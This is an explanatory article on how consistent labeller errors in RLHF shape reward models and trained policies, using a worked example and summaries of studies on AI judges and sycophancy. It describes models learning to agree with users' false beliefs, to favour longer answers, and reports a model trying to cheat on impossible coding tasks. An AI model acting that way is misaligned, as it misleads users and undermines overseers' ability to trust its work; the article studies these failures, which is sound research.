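# How consistent labeller errors on one category of questions shape models trained by reinforcement learning from feedback

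## How feedback training works and what makes an error systematic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness. A person who reads two answers can usually say which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern form of the method to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of an agent playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Today it is one stage of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

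Feedback training depends on the judgements being mostly right. Occasional mistakes by a labeller, the person or AI model that supplies the judgements, do limited harm. Mistakes do more harm when all the labellers make the same one every time a certain kind of question comes up. The training signal then favours the wrong answer on those questions, and nothing else in the procedure corrects this.

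### From two answers to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. If it is asked the same question a hundred times, it will give a range of answers, some far more often than others.

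To collect feedback, the developer samples two answers to the same question, and a labeller picks the better one. The developer records this choice as a preference label, which shows which answer won but not whether the labeller chose well. Checking that requires a gold label, a trusted correct judgement of the same answers, and researchers rarely have many gold labels. InstructGPT's developers collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

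People cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers fit a second model to predict what the labellers would have chosen. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer at the end that outputs the score. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

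Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

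For each comparison, the training program computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower the average across comparisons. The best-fitting scores reproduce the proportions in which labellers chose each answer, so whether an answer is correct affects its score only through the labellers' choices.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. The developer starts from a base policy, the model as it stood before this stage, and looks for the policy π that does best on

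average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term penalises the trained policy for drifting from the base policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the trained policy gives, we calculate how many times more probable that answer is now than under the base policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over all the answers the trained policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as training puts more probability on answers that the base policy seldom gave.

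The number β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes the penalty lighter, so training optimises more strongly for reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention, but many other writers, including Lambert, use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so a larger β restrains training more. Values of β can therefore be compared directly only between papers that use the same convention.

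Developers add the penalty to preserve the base policy's abilities, and because training a policy too far against an imperfect score tends to make it worse. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the base policy, so it discourages a change towards better answers exactly as much as an equally large change towards worse ones.

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

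### AI labellers, verifiers and group comparison

The labeller does not have to be human. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. The rest of the pipeline is unchanged. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's summary, and there may be many exceptions. Casper and colleagues point out that human mistakes can also be correlated across annotators.

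For mathematics and code, developers can often do without preference labels. A verifier, either a program or an AI judge, marks each answer right or wrong, and the policy receives a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers also make mistakes, either rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or failing to reward a right one (a false negative). In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) mention unit tests that cover only part of what a program should do, and rule-based checkers that reject correct answers over their formatting.

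Much of this training runs on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any such algorithm has to decide whether a given reward is good or bad *for that question*, since some questions are easy and others hard. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO drops the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the policy itself, and samples a group of answers to the same question instead. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

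advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If the verifier accepts one of four answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the accepted answer is in fact wrong and one of the rejected answers is right, the advantages are the same, so training makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable.

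Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the effect of a rare false positive. If the verifier accepts half the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1. If it accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no signal about which answers to prefer.

### Random and systematic errors

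The terms "random" and "systematic" error come from the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that it is generally assumed to average out to zero. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error. If its readings also vary unpredictably by a few hundred grams, it has random error too.

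Systematic error can also occur in labels, which are categories rather than quantities. *Systematic examination error*, an entry in IUPAC's standard terminology for chemistry, gives an example in which the true category is B. One round of examinations produces nine Cs, eight Ds and four Es alongside the correct Bs, and a second produces nine Cs and four Es but no Ds. The Cs and Es are the systematic error because they recur in both rounds.

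A random error in feedback training is a wrong label whose probability may depend on which answer is correct, but not on anything else about the question or the answers. For example, a labeller might mean to click the left-hand answer but click the right-hand one. This could happen on any comparison, and it gives no information about the question.

A question-dependent error recurs in the same direction on certain questions. For example, many people believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. When they judge two answers about whether the cake at a birthday party will make children hyperactive, they will tend to mark down the one that correctly says it won't. The same people may judge answers about tax or football well.

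In a response-dependent error, a feature of the answer misleads the labeller. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the familiar example that longer answers look more helpful. A labeller with this weakness prefers the worse answer when it is longer, whatever the question is about.

The distinction matters because the policy controls its answers but not the questions it receives. If an error depends on answer length, the policy can learn to write longer answers, and an occasional error can become much more common. Egashira and colleagues make this point about verifiers, noting that when errors are systematic, the rate of false verdicts can change during training as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. Training doesn't make users ask more questions about sugar, but it can change how often the policy answers those questions wrongly.

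Real errors are often question-dependent but also share a feature that the policy can learn. Suppose labellers prefer answers that agree with the user. This preference leads them to choose a wrong answer only when the user is wrong, so the errors are limited to those questions. But the wrong answers they choose all agree with the user, and the policy can learn to do the same.

### Why more labels do not help

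Suppose each labeller has a 30% chance of misjudging a comparison, independently of the others. A majority vote of eleven labellers is then wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong less than once in ten thousand. If each labeller instead has a 70% chance of being wrong on a particular question, the vote of eleven is wrong about 92% of the time and the vote of 101 almost always. Adding labels brings the result closer to what labellers typically think, so it helps only when their typical judgement is right.

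In practice a reward model may see just one label per comparison, and the averaging happens across many similar questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write down what survives it. Their concern is that stressful working conditions might shift raters' judgements, which remains a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared cause. Let p₀ be the share of labellers who would prefer answer a under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from conditions that shift this preference by δ(x) on questions of type x, the share in the data becomes

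p₀ + f × δ(x)

That expression does not include the number of labels. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels are shifted by 15 percentage points, so the data as a whole shifts by 3 points, however much data the developer buys. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the estimate less precise but does not change the 3-point shift. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

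Random labelling errors still affect the fitted scores after averaging over a large dataset. If labellers pick the worse answer by accident in 10% of comparisons, the better answer wins 90% of the time instead of 100%, so the scores are closer together than they should be, but in the right order. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why the order survives in ordinary classification. If labels flip at random with probability η, a rule whose true error rate is e disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. As long as η is below one half, the factor (1 − 2η) is positive, so a more accurate rule still disagrees with the labels less often. Above one half, the factor is negative and the more accurate rule disagrees more often.

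This is why most of the classical theory assumes error rates below one half. Diochnos surveys models in which the rate is uniform, varies from case to case or varies by region, and all of them usually require it to stay under 50%. An error rate can rise on hard questions and still meet that condition. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as typically of this sort, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy. When labellers split evenly on a hard question, their labels give the reward model no signal on it, but when most of them choose the wrong answer, the labels clearly favour that answer.

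### A running example

We can follow such an error through each stage with numbers from a small invented example. In 10% of questions, which we call category S, the user states a false belief. For example, a user might say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and ask how wide it must be. The right answer corrects the belief, and the wrong answer goes along with it. Shapira and colleagues use a set of prompts of just this kind to build their theory of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false.

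To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer is either right or wrong, and every comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one.

| | Category S | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 10% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which labellers prefer the right answer | 20% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which labellers prefer the wrong answer | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong answers from the base policy | 20% | 20% |

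Outside S, 10% of the labels are wrong, and these errors are random. The base policy is no worse on S than elsewhere, so any difference that training creates between the two groups of questions comes from the labels. If comparisons are spread evenly over the questions, 83% of all labels are correct.

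## Why labellers are wrong in the same direction

The running example assumes that four labellers in five prefer the wrong answer on category S. For that to happen, something has to mislead most of them at once. Researchers have measured several possible causes in people and in AI judges. Many of these studies have no gold labels, so they measure inconsistency or disagreement instead of error.

### People who cannot check the answer

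The simplest cause is missing knowledge. A labeller who knows no contract law can't tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one and has to rely on something else. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested what people do in this position. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

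After researching the questions, participants chose the right answer 74% of the time. A second group, which also had GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, scored 73%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without research would have scored 75%. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants grew more confident in the wrong answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. But participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were not simply copying GPT-4.

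When labellers who don't know the answer defer to GPT-4 like this, their errors become systematic. Fifty people who trust GPT-4 make their mistakes on the same 12 questions, instead of spreading them across all 48 as they would if they guessed independently.

A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. People who could chat with a language model outscored both the model and unaided people on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model at all. Conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this doesn't prove much by itself, but it fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the model when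 they don't. That strategy beats the person or the model alone, but it fails whenever the person doesn't know the answer and the model is wrong.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, preference labellers see two competing answers, which might help them. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 192 people worked with GPT-3.5. Those who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. The model alone scored 75%.

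### Judgements made up on the spot

People also rate things they have no settled view on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, a dataset of human scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful prompts are. They compared the scores that the same person gave to near-identical items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

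Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these swings have a direction, so averaging would not remove them as it would random ones. When they split the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure counts changed verdicts, and neither dataset has gold labels to show which verdict was right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe raters will tend to look reliable. The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Still, the raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiting different raters based on those characteristics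 would probably do little to reduce it. It is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

No one has measured how stressful working conditions affect raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who moderate distressing content and then rank chatbot answers could carry the strain from one task to the other. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than ranking. Preference datasets seldom record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so outsiders can't check whether strain carries over.

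### Comparing human labels with reward models

When there are no gold labels, researchers can compare human choices with those of reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues did this for the HH-RLHF comparisons (also called Anthropic-HH) in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). They took eight reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark and counted how many agreed with each human label.

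| Reward models that agree with the human label | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee therefore disagreed with about 26% of the labels. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 40 comparisons from each group, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". When no reward model agreed with the original label, the new annotators usually sided with the models. In one such case, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original labeller preferred the response that suggested asking the dog to the one that suggested a dog bed and toys. Among the labels that every model rejected and the new majority overturned, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain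 mislabelling.

The 26% is not a human error rate. The eight reward models learned from similar preference data, so their judgements are not independent, and they can share a preference that the original labellers lacked. In many harmlessness comparisons both answers were bad, so there was no right label. Elsewhere, some annotators preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question. A different method, mentioned earlier, classed 39% of the labels in the same dataset as noisy, which shows how much the estimate depends on how it is made. Neither percentage separates random from systematic error. Choosing "ask the dog", for example, looks like a slip or a joke, and there is no reason to expect other labellers to repeat it.

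### What AI judges get wrong

The evidence is better for AI judges, because researchers can test them on thousands of questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Models that solved more of the problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But their errors clustered. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave fewer wrong answers than weaker models, but when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and 73% of the time on MMLU. Both error rates are well above one half on a definable set of questions, which makes that set a real counterpart to category S.

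When a model acting as judge prefers its own wrong answer, this can look like self-preference, a tendency to favour its own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If authorship were the cause, the judge should have favoured the replacement much less often. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models', though on only 50 questions.

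So most of these errors happen because the judge can't answer the question itself. Switching to a judge that didn't write the answers removes the self-preference, but most of the errors remain if the new judge can't answer the same questions.

Newer models still show self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The effect weakened slightly when the judges were told which model had written each answer, and it was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Because the study compared judges with each other and not with a medically correct ranking, it can't separate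 favouritism from a failure to recognise errors. The training that led a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found no overall self-preference when models judged summaries of news articles.

Zarei and colleagues found a strong preference for length. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles, and the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Longer summaries may be more informative, but when the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%.

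People also prefer longer responses, though usually less than AI judges do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken dialogue systems, puts this preference at 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when people called a comparison a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The judges varied widely. GPT-4o-mini favoured length 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B 1.9 points less.

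Judges also respond to the order of the answers. In the summary experiment, between 24% and 53% of forced choices reversed when the researchers swapped the two summaries. Order bias is a smaller problem for training than length bias, because a developer can turn it into random error by randomising the order. Randomising the order doesn't remove length bias, because length is a property of the answer itself.

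### How many votes a panel is worth

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits how much they correct each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each question, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single judge.

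A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ, about 2.6.

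Some questions are hard for every judge, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this dataset. The judges also shared a bias towards calling sentence pairs contradictions, which accounted for about half of the confusions on questions that all nine got wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

The result closest to feedback training comes from 1,000 preference pairs with known answers. On these pairs, the panel was worth 2.0 votes, and its majority preferred the wrong answer 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the best single judge.

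Using judges from different companies helps less than one would expect. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling product data, reports somewhat better results. Its 21 judge configurations had an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which gave the panel about 2.6 effective votes in total. The panel still outperformed each of its individual judges.

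Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors overlap too, but less. The estimate treats the raters as interchangeable. It also scores them against the human majority, so any mistake that most people share counts as a right answer.

### Why agreement does not reveal a shared error

Developers often use agreement between labellers as a sign of quality. Suppose two labellers each choose the right answer with probability p, independently of one another. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

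p² + (1 − p)²

This comes to 0.68 whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. Agreement depends only on how lopsided the labellers' choices are, so it can't be used to tell which side is correct.

In the running example, labellers agree on 68% of comparisons in S and 82% elsewhere, which makes 80.6% overall. All three figures would be the same if labellers were right on 80% of S instead of wrong on 80%. If the misconception were more widespread, and 95% of labellers held it, they would agree on 90.5% of the comparisons in S, compared with 82% on the questions they mostly get right.

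Quality control can do harm when most labellers make the same error. A common precaution is to drop labellers who often disagree with the majority. On S, a majority of eleven labellers chooses the wrong answer about 99% of the time, so labellers who know the right answer look unreliable and may be dropped.

All nine judges in Kohli's panel gave the same verdict on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without gold labels. It lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

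Testing whether labellers agree with themselves has a similar limit. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else. A changed verdict can still prove an error. Zarei and colleagues note that swapping the order of two summaries can't change which is better, so a judge whose verdict changes must have been wrong one of the two times. But swapping catches only errors that depend on presentation. It would miss a labeller's mistaken belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, because the labeller believes it whichever answer comes first.

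### Tasks without clear criteria

Gold labels reveal these errors on mathematics problems, and a domain expert can spot them on questions about surgery, but nobody can supply reliable gold labels for some kinds of work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines the plan to have AI agents do one such kind of work, alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

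They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The problem tasks are those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Their main example is deciding whether a body of experiments shows that the next AI system is safe to deploy.

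The argument is that reviewers approve some flawed work on these tasks because it looks right to them. Agents trained on this approval learn to produce work that looks right, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones reviewers miss. The same flaw recurs across many pieces of research because the agents share weights and training data, and the reviewers share assumptions. Suppose someone combines the results of ten papers, each with a 30% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, all ten are misleading about six times in a million, but if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, they are all misleading 30% of the time.

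Scientists usually correct shared mistakes because later experiments expose them, as happened with the aether, the medium nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later experiments to do this, since the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

Measurements support some steps of the argument. Recchia and colleagues found that non-experts with time and a search engine did no better than they would have by deferring, and Kohli's results suggest that AI judgements overlap more than human ones. Chen and colleagues found that models that are better at a task also judge it better, which counts partly against the argument. The least supported step is the claim that errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research. Bowkis and colleagues cite misbehaviour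 by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. To measure the errors that people miss, they propose giving non-experts tasks that an expert can mark, or research problems whose answers are already known.

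## What the reward model learns from consistently wrong labels

Most labellers make the same mistake on questions in category S, so most labels there favour the wrong answer. Whether the reward model learns the mistake depends on whether it can distinguish questions in S from other questions, and on what the wrong answers in S have in common.

### Scores that match the labellers' odds

Take one kind of question, and let p be the share of comparisons in which labellers choose the wrong answer. The reward gap, d, is the average score of wrong answers minus the average score of right answers to the same question. A positive gap means that the reward favours the error. With one right and one wrong answer, the average training loss is

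loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d)

The slope of this loss as d changes is σ(d) − p. Training raises d while σ(d) is below p, lowers it while σ(d) is above p, and settles where the two are equal. Solving σ(d) = p gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gap is the labellers' log-odds of choosing the wrong answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of wrong choices to right ones. On S they chose the wrong answer four times as often as the right one, so the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39. On all other questions they chose the right answer nine times as often, so the gap is −ln 9 = −2.20. A reward model flexible enough to treat the two groups separately will learn both gaps.

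Random errors shrink the gap without reversing it, as long as they flip fewer than half of the choices. If labellers would choose the right answer 95% of the time without random errors, the gap is −2.94. Randomly flipping 20% of their choices shrinks it to −1.21, and flipping 40% shrinks it to −0.36. On S, where the errors are systematic, randomly flipping 10% of the choices would reduce the gap from +1.39 to +1.05, so the reward would still favour the wrong answer.

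### When the model cannot tell the category apart

If the reward model can recognise a correct answer but can't distinguish questions in S from others, it has to use one gap for all questions. Labellers preferred the right answer in 83% of all comparisons, so the best single gap is −ln(0.83/0.17) = −1.59. This model scores right answers higher everywhere, including on S, because the correct labels on other questions outnumber the wrong labels on S. However, the gap on other questions is smaller, at 1.59 points instead of 2.20. With these error rates, S would have to make up more than 57% of the comparisons before the model scored wrong answers higher.

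The crude model is therefore better, but an ordinary evaluation would rank it lower. Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts human choices on held-out comparisons. The crude model always picks the right answer, so it matches 83% of the labels, while the flexible model picks the wrong answer on S and matches 89%. Against gold labels, the crude model would score 100% and the flexible one 90%.

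The flexible model also has a lower training loss, averaging 0.34 per comparison against 0.46 for the crude model, so any adjustment that helps a model distinguish S from other questions will tend to lower the loss. Reward models are usually language models, so they can often detect that a user has stated a belief, and many can also detect that the belief is false.

Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied one that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. It had 435 million parameters, which is small for a language model. An earlier version, trained only on the other three datasets, matched the human labeller's choice between two answers in 57% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons. The later version matched it in 74%, so it still contradicted 26% of the HH-RLHF labels it was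 trained on. In 8% of comparisons, the earlier version matched the human's choice and the later one did not.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the comparisons. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the comparisons where both versions of the reward model also agreed with that label, but on only 34% of those where neither did. One would expect this gap if the reward model overrode isolated labels that conflicted with the pattern in the rest of the data. The gap could also reflect ambiguous comparisons or a bias that the two AI systems share, and there are no gold labels to show which explanation is right. Even if the reward model does override isolated mistakes, this gives no protection from a mistake that most labellers repeat, because that mistake is itself a pattern in the data.

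### When the wrong answers share a feature

A reward model scores answers by features that recur across many questions, so an error learned from some comparisons can affect how it scores other answers. For example, suppose the model uses two features: whether an answer is correct, and whether it agrees with a belief the user has stated. Suppose also that users state no belief in the 90% of questions outside S.

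Outside S, neither answer agrees with a stated belief, so only correctness separates them. The weight on correctness has to be 2.20 to match the labels. On S, the wrong answer agrees with the user and the right answer doesn't, so the gap is the agreement weight minus the correctness weight. For that to equal 1.39, the agreement weight has to be 3.58:

score = 2.20 × (answer is correct) + 3.58 × (answer agrees with the user)

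This formula fits every comparison in the example as well as the flexible model does, but it also scores answers on topics the labellers never saw. For example, a user might believe that the Pacific is smaller than the Atlantic. Few labellers share that belief, and they would have picked the correction nine times in ten. The formula still scores the false answer 1.39 higher because it agrees with the user.

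| Reward model | Gap on S | Gap where the user states no belief | Gap on false beliefs about new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −1.59 | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| Correctness and agreement | +1.39 | −2.20 | +1.39 |
| Labellers' own log-odds | +1.39 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

When the user is right, the same model scores the correct answer 5.78 points above the incorrect one, because the correct answer receives both weights. A test set of true beliefs and neutral questions would therefore not reveal the problem.

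How far the error spreads depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Suppose half of the false-belief comparisons came from topics that labellers judge well. Labellers would then prefer the wrong answer 45% of the time overall, and the gap would be −0.20 on every false belief, old or new. The model would score right answers slightly higher, because the good labels offset the bad ones within the same feature. If the model could also use the topic as a feature, it could learn each group separately, and the error would return on the topics where labellers are usually wrong. Added capacity can therefore let a model learn an error, but it can also confine the error to the questions where labellers make it.

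Revel and colleagues estimated weights of this kind for the OpenAssistant model. They had GPT-4 Turbo record which of 19 features each text showed, and used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other features constant. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, whereas it had subtracted 0.85 in the earlier version of the model. HH-RLHF's creators wanted to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, not eloquence, but eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40 in the earlier version. When the researchers rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the model became more likely to contradict the human labels.

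These weights describe one small model, and they depend on GPT-4 Turbo recognising the features correctly. They do show that a reward model can reward an unintended feature alongside the ones its developers intended. This happens before the policy changes, and an error can then spread further through the policy's own parameters.

### From single pairs to many answers

Real questions have many possible right and wrong answers, and labellers may find some wrong answers much more appealing than others. Shapira and colleagues extend the calculation to this case. They consider questions in which the user has a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, show how labellers trade agreement against correctness. Their bias statistic averages the log-odds over these pairs:

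B = average of ln[ P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) ]

The average weights each pair by how often the base policy would produce it. In the running example, every mixed pair in S has the same odds, so B is 1.39.

Theorem 4 in their paper covers labellers whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, meaning that some set of scores would reproduce all their choice probabilities exactly. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the average reward gap is then positive if and only if B is positive. In the proof, the training loss is the sum of the unpredictability of the labellers' choices, which no model can reduce, and the KL divergence between the labellers' probabilities and the model's, which is zero only when they match. The best model therefore matches the labellers' probabilities on every pair, and averaging over the mixed pairs gives a gap equal to B.

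B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% flatter the user so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the crude ones, with a weighted average of −0.09, so corrections have the higher mean reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100% if the rare losses are lopsided enough.

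That result offers limited reassurance because the tactful answers that agree still score higher than the corrections. The mean gap also predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, the direction depends more on which answers score highest.

Human choices may also not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, two agreeing and two correcting. One agreeing answer beats a correction 98% of the time, that correction beats the other correction 94% of the time, and the other correction beats the same agreeing answer 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because each answer would need a higher score than the one it beats. The reward model can only approximate these choices, and in this example it ends up with a gap of −0.07, although B is +0.32.

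Theorem 5 limits how much such a compromise can matter. Let ε be the average difference between the labellers' probabilities and the model's on mixed pairs, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

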